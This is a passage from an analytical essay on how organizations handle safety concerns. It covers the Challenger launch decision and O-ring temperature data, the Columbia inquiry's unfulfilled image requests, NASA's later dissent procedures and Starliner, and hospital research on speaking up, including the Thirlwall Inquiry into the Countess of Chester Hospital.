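Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Both men said this after seven people had died, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would have done that night. Still, the omission removed any chance that they would act.

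### What the charts left out

Thiokol's engineers had prepared 13 charts, some by hand. By one count, six had no figures on O-ring temperature or damage, and six more had figures on only one of the two. The engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two of the 24 previous flights. One was the 53°F flight with the black soot. The other flew at 75°F in October 1985, and gas leaked past its primary rings too.

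Somebody on the call soon cited the warm flight as evidence against a temperature effect. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far more. Black grease covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around its joints, while the grease on the warm flight was gray and covered arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. The test results were also mixed. Four boosters fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F hadn't leaked, and Mulloy cited two small tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F.

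Field joints had suffered damage on seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. In a list of those seven alone, the Commission noted, the temperatures look unremarkable. The picture changes when the flights without damage are included:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

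The table omits one warm flight whose boosters sank. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the cutoff for cold flights was chosen after seeing the results, and one of the four showed only signs of heat on an O-ring.

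The air pressure used to test the field joints was another possible cause of the damage. From February 1984, technicians tested them at a higher pressure, 200 pounds per square inch, which could blow holes in the putty and let gas jets reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But even among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage was more common in the cold, occurring on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones.

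The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fits a curve to the same flights. With p as the chance that gas erodes a given primary ring and t as the temperature in Fahrenheit, the fit at the higher test pressure is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

The formula gives each ring about a 1 percent chance of eroding at 75°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. The boosters had six field joints in total, so it predicts two eroded rings at 53°F, which is what happened, and between five and six at 31°F.

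For the shuttle to be lost, more had to happen than the erosion of a primary ring. Gas also had to get past that ring (29 percent of eroded rings, in the flight data) and erode the backup (another 29 percent), and the backup then had to fail. Nobody knew the probability of that last step, because no backup had ever failed. If it was 25 percent, the chance of losing the shuttle at 31°F was between 1 and 12 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Multiplying the central estimates gives 11 percent, which is so near the top of the range that the range may be too low. If an eroded backup always failed, the range would be 4 to 40 percent. The National Academies offer these estimates only to illustrate the method.

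Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. When they allowed for uncertainty in the 31°F estimate, the median was still at least 13 percent, but the mean was at least 16 percent because the true risk might have been much higher. The 31°F estimates are extrapolations, since the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer.

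Even 2 percent is a high risk. A program that launched 25 times at 60°F would have about a 40 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle (1 − 0.98²⁵). Given these numbers, Ebeling's unvoiced view that Thiokol should ship no more boosters seems more justified than the 53°F limit the engineers proposed.

### Would a better graph have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an authority on the display of data, blamed the accident largely on the engineers' charts. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had plotted damage against temperature for every flight. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* repeats the claim without hedging, stating that Tufte's slide "would have saved the astronauts".

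Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn this graph because they didn't have the temperatures. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at each launch, along with other data, and had received none of it. Air temperature wouldn't have been enough anyway. On the January 1985 flight, the air was 64°F at launch, but the O-rings were at 53°F after days of cold weather. They argue that Tufte's graph mixes the two kinds of temperature. It also scores every kind of damage, although the engineers most feared *blow-by*, hot gas rushing past a ring that has not sealed.

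This is a good defense of the engineers, although one of its authors had his own reputation at stake. It is less convincing on the value of the missing data. Robison and colleagues write that nobody needs a scatterplot to see the risk of flying at 29°F after leaks at 75°F and 53°F. But a skeptic who saw only those two flights could easily conclude that leaks happened at any temperature. The 16 warm flights without damage would have answered that objection. NASA could presumably have supplied the weather records, so the missing graph was at least as much its failure as Thiokol's.

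A graph also probably wouldn't have settled the matter. Thiokol's managers had accepted their engineers' advice without one, then rejected the advice after hearing NASA's reaction, even though the engineers' evidence hadn't changed.

### Pressure to launch

Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure, and the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to worry about losing that customer, because Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if the seal problem dragged on.

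Some evidence points the other way. NASA had called off a launch that day because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to lose a day for safety. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch if Thiokol advised against it. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, although he would have found it hard to admit otherwise.

Mulloy's explanation suggests that he worried more about a new rule than about losing one morning. He said Thiokol was in effect proposing a minimum temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that such a rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. He seems to have exaggerated how much the rule would delay launches, since all 24 flights had launched at 53°F or above. Schedule pressure probably helps to explain why NASA pushed back so hard, but not why Mulloy and Hardy believed the joint would hold.

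### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation for that belief in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time engineers found damage, they studied it, found a reason to consider it tolerable and came to treat it as normal, which made the next damage look less alarming. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. It can happen without bad intent and with little rule-breaking, because people follow the accepted procedures at each step.

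The history of the seals fits this account well. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings, but within a few years NASA was approving flights because erosion was within its "experience base". Aldrich found after the accident that the booster office had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the reports that would have reached him. Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich about the teleconference because his own level of management was responsible for the matter and had resolved it without breaking any launch rule. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

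The account fits other parts of the record less well. Boisjoly wrote in his July memo that people had "mistakenly accepted" the risk, and Ray had been objecting since 1977, so not everyone saw the damage as normal. Marshall also didn't report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, although NASA's procedures required it to. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, describes the Commission's harsher verdict that managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident.

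The gradual acceptance Vaughan describes also took years, whereas Thiokol changed its advice in half an hour. Her account explains why NASA found the original advice not to launch so surprising, but something else must have happened during the call to make Thiokol reverse it.

### Who had to prove what

Before an ordinary launch, a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait. Lund said he only noticed the change several days later.

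The engineers couldn't meet that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers had a plausible mechanism, mixed test results, one bad flight and no experience of launching below 53°F.

The same estimate of a 1 to 12 percent chance of disaster could lead to either a delay or a launch, depending on which side had to prove its case. If those who wanted to launch had to show that the risk was below 1 percent, they couldn't, and the shuttle would stay on the ground. It would fly if those who wanted to wait had to show that disaster was more likely than not, and a better speaker or a firmer challenge would have made little difference under that rule.

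Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Russell, who thought the call was "very much like a Flight Readiness Review". Mulloy thought Thiokol wanted to add a launch rule, and whoever proposes a change might reasonably have to justify it. McDonald believed Thiokol had qualified the booster only down to 40°F, so he saw launching at a lower temperature as the change that needed justifying. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel barely cools in a few hours even in extreme cold.

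Another contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, had a similar experience the next morning. Ice had formed all over the launch tower, and Rockwell's engineers couldn't tell where it would fly at ignition. John Peller, the company's vice president of engineering, said he had told NASA that "we cannot prove it is safe". He added that NASA normally asked contractors to prove safety. The Commission agreed that NASA appeared to want proof of danger instead. Two cases in twelve hours, involving different companies and hazards, make it less likely that Lund invented the switch to excuse himself.

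Rockwell also hedged its objection. The president of its shuttle division had told his managers to make sure NASA understood it was not safe to launch. But the message that reached Aldrich was that Rockwell could not assure a safe flight, and he did not take this as a request to stop. A written limit would have helped both contractors, much as fixed checkpoints on approach help a first officer. Thomas, the launch director, said he would have expected the 53°F limit to appear in the launch rules and would have obeyed it.

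### Objections that came to nothing

NASA launched despite Rockwell's warning, and the ice played no part in the accident. If the O-rings had held, few people would remember the warning, and some managers might have concluded that Rockwell worried too much. The ice was still dangerous, and the Commission thought the decision to launch with it was questionable.

Challenger could easily have returned safely despite Boisjoly's warning. At a risk of 13 percent, about 87 of every 100 such launches would. After a safe return, the managers would have had another reason to discount the engineers, and there would have been no inquiry. The advice to wait would have been equally sound whether or not the shuttle returned. Ray's objections in the 1970s were followed by 24 safe flights, which must have made his objections look weaker every year.

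The Commission examined the one launch in this series that ended in disaster, so its report can't show how often engineers object before a launch or how often their objections prove unfounded. If NASA's engineers often raised last-minute doubts about hardware that then worked, Mulloy's skepticism would be easier to understand. He did testify that his office handled many problems without telling Aldrich. To judge how well NASA listened in general, researchers would need records of the launches it delayed and those it approved over an objection.

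Hindsight also affects the testimony. Everyone who described the teleconference knew how the flight had ended, and no witness gained by remembering that he had favored launching. In *Accountability*, Boisjoly says he sued both Thiokol and NASA, partly over his lost salary and "ruined career", so he had a stake in how people saw that night. But the main facts don't depend on his account. Lund, Mulloy and Hardy all confirmed that Thiokol first advised against launching, NASA disputed the advice, and Thiokol then reversed it.

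## The Columbia inquiry: engineers who asked for images and did not get them

A piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing during its launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers who were worried about the damage wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. They were asking for less than Thiokol's engineers, who had advised NASA not to launch Challenger seventeen years earlier. NASA's managers cancelled the request. When Columbia returned on February 1, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

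The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints many of the emails, log entries and meeting transcripts from the flight. People wrote or said these things before they knew how the flight would end, so hindsight affects them less than it affects the testimony about Challenger.

### The strike and the missing pictures

Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece 21 to 27 inches long broke off and hit the wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). It struck near the front edge, where panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) protected the wing from the heat of re-entry. Tiles protected the underside.

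NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. But foam had damaged tiles since the first shuttle flight, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights, another case of the normalization of deviance. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted managers to class this as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it before the next launch. Managers gave it a lower status and let the deadline for dealing with it slip until after Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the Columbia mission, had attended the review that accepted the foam risk, and when she reread the reasoning during the flight, she called it "lousy".

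The photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing.

A group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, tried to calculate the damage instead. They used a model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The Board estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. A similar model predicted that debris would penetrate the RCC if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had an impact angle of 21 degrees. The engineers discounted this result too, because the model assumed the debris was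 ice, which is denser than foam.

The team knew these judgments were shaky. Some parts of the wing were much more vulnerable than others, so the engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had hit.

### Three requests

The Board identified three separate requests for images:

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, in person | Agreed to look into it, and called a military representative on January 22 |
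| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, after his engineers raised concerns | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, by phone | Asked a military liaison what it would take, stressing that this was not yet a request |
| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, the Debris Assessment Team's NASA co-chair | Paul Shack, his manager in the engineering directorate, by email | Told him the next day that the shuttle program was not asking for outside images |

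None of the three went through the usual channel. During a flight, a request was supposed to go from the engineers' support room to Ham's team and then to the flight dynamics officer, who would contact the military. Hale also tried to start the official process by asking a colleague in mission operations to have that officer make the request.

The military began identifying cameras and telescopes it could use. Austin then told Ham what he and Hale had done. She asked several senior managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and each said no. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m. on January 22, within 90 minutes of Hale's call.

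Ham didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team, although it was studying the strike. She later said she hadn't known that its members wanted images. That may be true, since the managers she asked didn't speak for the team. Austin probably mentioned to her that White had called, but it isn't clear whether he explained that White's engineers were on the team.

Ham also argued that turning the shuttle to show the wing would interrupt science experiments. Managers thought earlier pictures from orbit had been poor, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could now photograph. According to notes the Board obtained, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

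About an hour after the cancellation, she asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was never a danger to the shuttle. Austin answered "NO" that afternoon and listed the RCC panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, also wrote that a large enough piece of foam could lead to a hole burning through the shuttle's skin, though he expected only minor damage on this flight. The managers had a written warning that foam could destroy the shuttle, but they did not renew the request for images.

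### Proving a need for images without images

United Space Alliance told the Debris Assessment Team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. The engineers thought the need was obvious, but they couldn't point to a rule that required pictures. To get the pictures, they would have had to show that the damage was dangerous, but they wanted the pictures to find out whether it was.

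As before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who were worried. This time they had to meet it just to get more evidence.

The team also wrongly thought managers had considered its request and rejected it, when Ham had mainly been stopping Hale's and Austin's calls to the military. If the team had known this, it might have tried again through the official channel.

The Board criticized managers for asking who wanted the photos instead of whether the photos were worth having. Managers had some reason to insist on proper channels, because an agency can't have several people independently asking the military for help. But they applied the rule unevenly, because they relied on Schomburg's informal advice that the damage was only a maintenance problem, although he was not an expert on RCC.

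### Rocha's unsent email

Rocha had emailed a manager on January 19 to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but got no answer. In his request to Shack two days later, he asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help and warned that without better images the team's answers could range from acceptable to "horrible".

After he learned of the refusal, he wrote a much stronger email. He called the refusal "the wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer" and said that severe damage could present "potentially grave hazards". He asked to speak with the head of engineering before Ham's team next met. He reminded his readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe, and added, "Yes, it's that serious."

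Rocha printed this email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he didn't want to jump the chain of command, and that, having already raised the need for images with Shack, he would defer to management.

The next day, Barbara Conte of mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would still have to approve the request, and he doubted the team could persuade them without definitive data. He seems to have declined more because he expected to fail than because he was afraid. Other members of the team did describe fear, telling the Board that people who questioned a mission's safety risked ridicule from peers and managers.

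Conte and a colleague still raised the matter with Leroy Cain, the flight director for Columbia's launch and return. Cain checked with a colleague and replied that the shuttle program didn't want images, so he considered it "a dead issue".

Rocha asked in writing for images, did not get them, and then held back his strongest warning, so it would be misleading to describe him simply as silent or as ignored. Someone who read only the emails he sent would underestimate how worried he was.

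He later became less worried. On January 26, after contractors told him they were confident in their analysis of the landing gear door, he wrote to managers that even serious damage there posed no "safety of flight" issue. The next day a manager asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that the flight was safe. They all did, although most structural engineers at the center still wanted pictures. By then, asking for objections would not have helped much, because the flawed analysis had reassured the engineers as well as the managers.

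### How the uncertainty disappeared

NASA's rules required Ham's team to meet every day of the mission, but it met five times in 16 days. At its meeting on January 21, she said the foam was "not really a factor during the flight", because she thought little could be done about any damage. She was more interested in whether the foam would affect the next launch.

On January 24, the Debris Assessment Team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers' support room. So many engineers came that people lined the hallway. The team stressed how much it didn't know but concluded that its analysis did not show a threat to the flight. It had considered including a slide about the need for images but decided against it.

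One slide had a title about the "conservatism" of the test data, and only its last line showed that the foam was far larger than anything tested. Edward Tufte, who had criticized the Challenger charts, argued that the title should have said the models were irrelevant. As with those charts, a better slide might have helped, but managers had formed their view of the foam long before they saw the slide.

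The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after it began, McCormack summarized it for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit. Ham asked whether "no burn through" meant "no catastrophic damage", leaving only tile repairs, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis. When Schomburg supported the conclusion, some people on the phone line couldn't hear him. The official minutes left out the discussion of the strike.

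Elsewhere, Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist, worried that heat might burst the shuttle's tires. He simulated landings with two flat tires, working after hours because managers hadn't asked for the simulations and astronauts were using the simulator. He sent his favorable results to a wide group and his worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. None of these concerns reached Ham's team. Astronauts could have survived flat tires, so his work wouldn't have revealed the real danger, but it shows that good news could reach more people than bad news even when the same person sent both.

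### Asking for information instead of a delay

Thiokol's engineers had recommended a clear limit of 53°F. Someone had to overrule them, and people later knew who had. The Columbia engineers made no recommendation about the flight, so managers could drop the matter without rejecting a safety warning. Engineers had also left a record of growing concern about the O-rings, but the Board found no such record about foam, so a manager in 2003 had less reason to expect trouble.

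A request for information should normally be easier to grant than a request to stop, because it disrupts less and needs less evidence behind it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 5 percent chance of fatal damage, a 50 percent chance that looking would reveal it, and a 50 percent chance that NASA could then save the crew. Looking would have a 1.25 percent chance (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5) of saving the seven people on board. That is easily worth a few hours of lost science, even though the shuttle is probably fine.

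If NASA could not save the crew, looking for damage had no benefit, however likely the damage was. Ham's belief that nothing could be done therefore mattered as much as her belief that the foam was harmless. The belief that action is futile usually explains why people don't speak up, but here it also gave managers a reason not to listen, even though they had never studied whether the crew could be saved.

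### Could NASA have saved the crew?

After the accident, the Board asked NASA to work this out. NASA assumed that managers would request images by January 18, that the images would be inconclusive, and that astronauts would find the hole on a spacewalk on January 20. The crew would then rest more to make the air last. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide would run out first, around February 15.

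Another shuttle, Atlantis, was due to launch on March 1. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown it alongside Columbia, whose crew would have crossed over in spacesuits. The Board called this "challenging but feasible", but the rescue would have exposed the astronauts on Atlantis to the same foam hazard. Columbia's crew could instead have tried to plug the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of frozen water, which NASA rated as high risk.

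The rescue depended on finding the damage before January 22, the day Ham stopped the request. If she had let it continue, and the military had taken pictures on January 23 and a spacewalk had followed two days later, NASA would have found the hole five days later than in its study. That would have used up the whole five-day margin between Atlantis being ready and the air running out, and the crew would also have started saving air later. Hale's five-day delay in acting on Page's request may therefore have been as harmful as the cancellation.

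During the inquiry, its chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, according to the journalist Tim Furniss. Listening to the engineers would have given the crew a chance of survival, but probably not a large one.

### Why the Board blamed the organization

The Board held individuals responsible for their decisions but argued that replacing them would not solve the problem. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the space centers still got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

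During Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the meetings but asked few questions. NASA's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle's managers when a colleague told him about a possible request for images. On January 29, his office again discussed a military offer to take images. Another senior official accepted the offer on the condition that taking them didn't interfere with the mission, but the military took none.

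The Board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, whose ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The program's leaders encouraged minority opinions and expected managers to examine a decision critically themselves if nobody disagreed with it. That practice might have helped on January 24, when Ham's team heard no objection and moved on. But the Navy's reactors were a more mature technology than the shuttle, so its record can't show how much the practice contributed to safety.

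One chapter of the report argues that the same organizational failures caused both shuttle accidents. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Diane Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, which applies a theory she had developed in her book on Challenger. The emails and transcripts support much of the argument, but the chapter is not independent confirmation of her theory.

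### What NASA changed

The Board wanted an *independent technical authority*, a group of engineers who would control the technical requirements and decide when to waive them. Program managers would remain responsible for cost and schedule but could no longer waive those requirements for their own hardware.

NASA now gives engineering, safety and health officials a separate line of authority, with funding that doesn't come from the programs they oversee. In 2003 it set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does independent tests and analyses of difficult problems. Someone in Rocha's position could ask the center to check a model like Crater.

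NASA's rules for managing space flight programs also include a formal dissent procedure. A team member who disagrees with a decision can choose to support it anyway or to dissent. A dissent works like this:

1. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what they recommend. If the matter is urgent, they can present this orally.
2. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
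3. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter.
4. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal upward, as far as the head of NASA.

This would have addressed Rocha's stated reason for not sending his email, because an engineer who follows the procedure isn't jumping the chain of command. It would also have required someone to explain the refusal in writing, which could have revealed that nobody had considered the team's request.

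But Rocha would have had to decide to use it. He thought managers were unlikely to change their minds, and a formal dissent can make a disagreement more awkward. He would also have had only a few days, because by January 26 he no longer thought the damage threatened the flight. The procedure is better suited to someone who opposes a decision than to someone who is unsure and wants more information.

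### The Starliner flight

NASA's handling of Boeing's Starliner capsule was a later test of the agency's safety culture. Starliner took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned stay of 8 to 14 days, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. After the capsule had propulsion problems, NASA brought it back without the astronauts, who came home months later in a SpaceX capsule.

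This was nearly the opposite of the Columbia decision, because NASA didn't wait for proof that the capsule was dangerous. Starliner then landed safely, but that doesn't make the caution a mistake.

NASA's investigation of the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner found hardware failures, gaps in testing the capsule's fitness to fly, and cultural problems (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). It also faulted NASA's model for overseeing Boeing (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, criticized decision-making and leadership that he warned could erode the agency's safety culture (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

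NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, about 20 months after launch. The delay resembles the decision in 2002 not to call the foam loss an anomaly. In both cases, managers knew about the problem but did not label it as seriously as it warranted. A dissent procedure can't easily fix this, because people who all know about a problem can still disagree about how serious it is.

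## Hospital observation and inquiries: which concerns are raised and what becomes of them

Inquiries work backwards from a disaster, so they reveal little about the concerns people raise on an ordinary day. Researchers observing a hospital ward can see many more of these, including ones that staff settle in a few seconds.

### Corrections on the ward

Tarrant and colleagues (2017) spent over 900 hours observing 19 English intensive care units and held 98 interviews. Staff had many informal ways of raising a concern, such as hints, humor and a quiet word, and these often worked, according to Patient Safety Learning's *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*. Most opportunities to raise a concern probably come up in routine work, although policy has mostly focused on whistleblowers.

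In an invented example, a nurse sees a doctor about to handle a patient's drip with unwashed hands. She holds out the hand gel, or asks whether the sink is broken. The doctor cleans his hands and carries on. Raters in the hospital simulations would have given her a 2 out of 5 for hinting, even though the hint worked.

Formal reports miss this kind of correction. To report it, the nurse would have to stop work and fill in a form about a mistake that harmed nobody, naming a colleague who had already corrected it. The hospital's records therefore overrepresent problems that staff didn't resolve by speaking informally to each other.

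Informal correction has drawbacks too. If ten nurses each remind the same doctor to wash his hands, the unit may never learn that he keeps forgetting. Tarrant and colleagues found that staff's use of these strategies varied by profession and rank, and a joke that works between two nurses may be risky for a junior talking to a consultant (a senior specialist). The description "often effective" also doesn't give a success rate. The observers spent an average of about 47 hours in each unit, and staff may have been more careful or polite while someone was watching.

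### What makes a concern voiceable

*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues, 2022) used 165 interviews at three hospitals in two countries to examine how people decide whether they have a concern to raise, a judgment they make before they speak up or even hint. In this study, something is a *voiceable concern* if the person who notices it sees it as a concern and thinks they could or should raise it. The researchers identified four influences on this judgment: how certain the person is, whether the problem lies in a system or in someone's conduct, how forgivable it seems, and how normal it has become.

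One interviewee watched a doctor insert a chest drain, a tube that lets air or fluid out of the chest. The patient "seemed to be in excruciating pain", and the doctor wouldn't stop. The interviewee wondered whether the doctor was doing it wrong but said nothing.

The interviewee gave uncertainty as the reason. Drains usually hurt, and they had seen several put in but had never done it themselves. In a similar case, a nurse watched a doctor syringe a patient's ears while the patient told him to stop. The doctor said the pain was just the wax. In both cases, the person whose work was in doubt was also the one best qualified to judge it.

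The interviewee didn't mention the other three influences, but they could easily have applied. Staff generally found system problems easier to raise because they seemed factual, fixable and nobody's fault. One person reported that a lab result had arrived two days late, even though the result was normal. If the patient had been in pain because the ward had run out of local anesthetic, the interviewee could have reported a supply problem without accusing anyone, whereas a comment about the drain would have been a comment on the doctor's skill or his indifference to pain.

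The doctor might also have been a trainee, or near the end of a very long shift. Another interviewee said nobody had reported someone who did a procedure incorrectly, because the person was still learning and the patient was not harmed. People were more willing to forgive a one-off lapse than a pattern, but if a doctor hurts five patients, each in front of a different colleague, each colleague sees only one lapse.

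Finally, the interviewee might have asked a colleague and heard that this doctor always does drains that way. Someone who complained about a different doctor was told "that's just Dr Blah Blah, he does that". Dixon-Woods and colleagues compare this to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

By this point, the witness has come to see the patient's agony as part of a difficult procedure done by a tired trainee whose manner is already known. Nobody has threatened the witness, so making it safer to speak would not help much, and neither would a script such as CUS. A ward rule requiring doctors to pause whenever a patient asks them to might help more, because the witness could cite it without knowing anything about chest drains.

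The interviews can't show how often each influence keeps people quiet. The participants were volunteers, the researchers did not observe them at work, and people may not know what shaped their own judgment.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

A suspicion that a colleague is deliberately harming patients is especially hard to voice because it is usually uncertain, it concerns someone's conduct, and most staff have never seen such a case. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in northwest England, consultants voiced such a suspicion about Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit for newborn babies.

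Juries in 2023 and 2024 convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Courts rejected her appeals, and her lawyers have since taken the case to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send it back to the Court of Appeal. The Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into how the hospital handled the matter, did not examine whether the convictions were right. Former senior managers asked Lady Justice Thirlwall, who chaired the inquiry, to pause it while the Commission considered the case. She refused and said she would find a total failure of safeguarding whatever the Commission decided, according to an article reposted by Patient Safety Learning. She published her final report on September 15, 2026.

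Whether managers handled the consultants' concerns properly is largely separate from whether Letby harmed the babies, because managers had to respond to the suspicion without knowing whether it was true. Thirlwall's criticism of how managers treated the concerns doesn't depend on Letby's guilt. But Thirlwall also concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies, which assumes that Letby harmed them.

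The main events, based largely on the chapter list of the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Two babies die and another collapses within a week |
| August 2015 to February 2016 | More babies die or collapse; concerns grow and the hospital holds reviews |
| February 2016 | The Care Quality Commission, the national regulator, inspects the hospital |
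| Late June 2016 | Doctors and managers discuss the concerns after the deaths of two triplets |
| July 2016 | The hospital downgrades the unit, the board meets, and managers move Letby to other work |
| September 2016 to January 2017 | The hospital deals with a formal grievance from Letby |
| May 2017 | The hospital contacts the police |

Experienced consultants thought the clinical signs in the first two deaths were unusual, according to the BBC's coverage of the opening of the Thirlwall Inquiry. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) says that clinicians raised the possibility of deliberate harm "at an early stage" and that repeated failures to act followed.

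Until July 2016, the delay left Letby caring for babies. After that, the hospital took ten more months to contact the police and did not tell parents what was happening. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, suggests that the board's decision in July may have had consequences for other babies. Because Letby stopped clinical work that month, the decision probably had more effect on the investigation and the families.

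### Reviews instead of the police

Managers responded to the consultants' concerns by holding meetings, reducing the level of care the unit provided, moving the nurse, and bringing in the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health and other outside doctors. But these steps were better suited to finding out whether the unit was well run than whether somebody was hurting babies. Thirlwall found that the Royal College should have known as soon as the hospital engaged it that this was a matter for the police. She also faulted the Care Quality Commission for not asking the right questions.

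A review can delay action more effectively than a refusal. A consultant whose manager refuses to act can go to someone else, but if the manager orders a review, the consultant may feel he has to wait for the results, and pressing the point in the meantime can look unreasonable. Some of the delay was not innocent, though. Thirlwall described "an exercise in spin" to avoid involving the police, and Ham summarizes her finding that three senior executives acted to protect the hospital's reputation.

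Letby filed a grievance about how the hospital had treated her. The hospital upheld it, and managers had the consultants apologize to her. The grievance turned a question about patients into a dispute between staff. A grievance procedure has to be fair to the employee who brings it, but it isn't designed to find out why babies died. Even so, its result could have looked like evidence that the consultants were wrong.

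A non-executive director, formerly chief executive of a local authority, also objected. The directors accepted the executives' plan at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016, but he thought Letby would pose a risk even under supervision. He told the nursing director directly and kept the chair informed. Other directors sided with the chair, who thought the executives had done enough. Ham finds it strange that the inquiry did not criticize the board, since NHS rules make it ultimately responsible for the quality of care.

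Non-executive directors typically work three or four days a month and rely on the executives for information. At Chester, the board therefore judged the consultants' concerns largely on information from executives whom the consultants had failed to persuade. Ham would like more directors with clinical experience. Such directors might ask better questions, but they would still need a way to hear from doctors directly.

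Speaking up remained difficult after the hospital's leadership changed. HSJ's *Countess Of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* reports that a later chief executive, Susan Gilby, met "great resistance" when she prepared to admit the hospital's mistakes. The trust's chair resigned in 2025 after a tribunal found that he had unfairly forced her out because she raised concerns about his bullying.

### Bristol, Mid Staffordshire and the deaf effect

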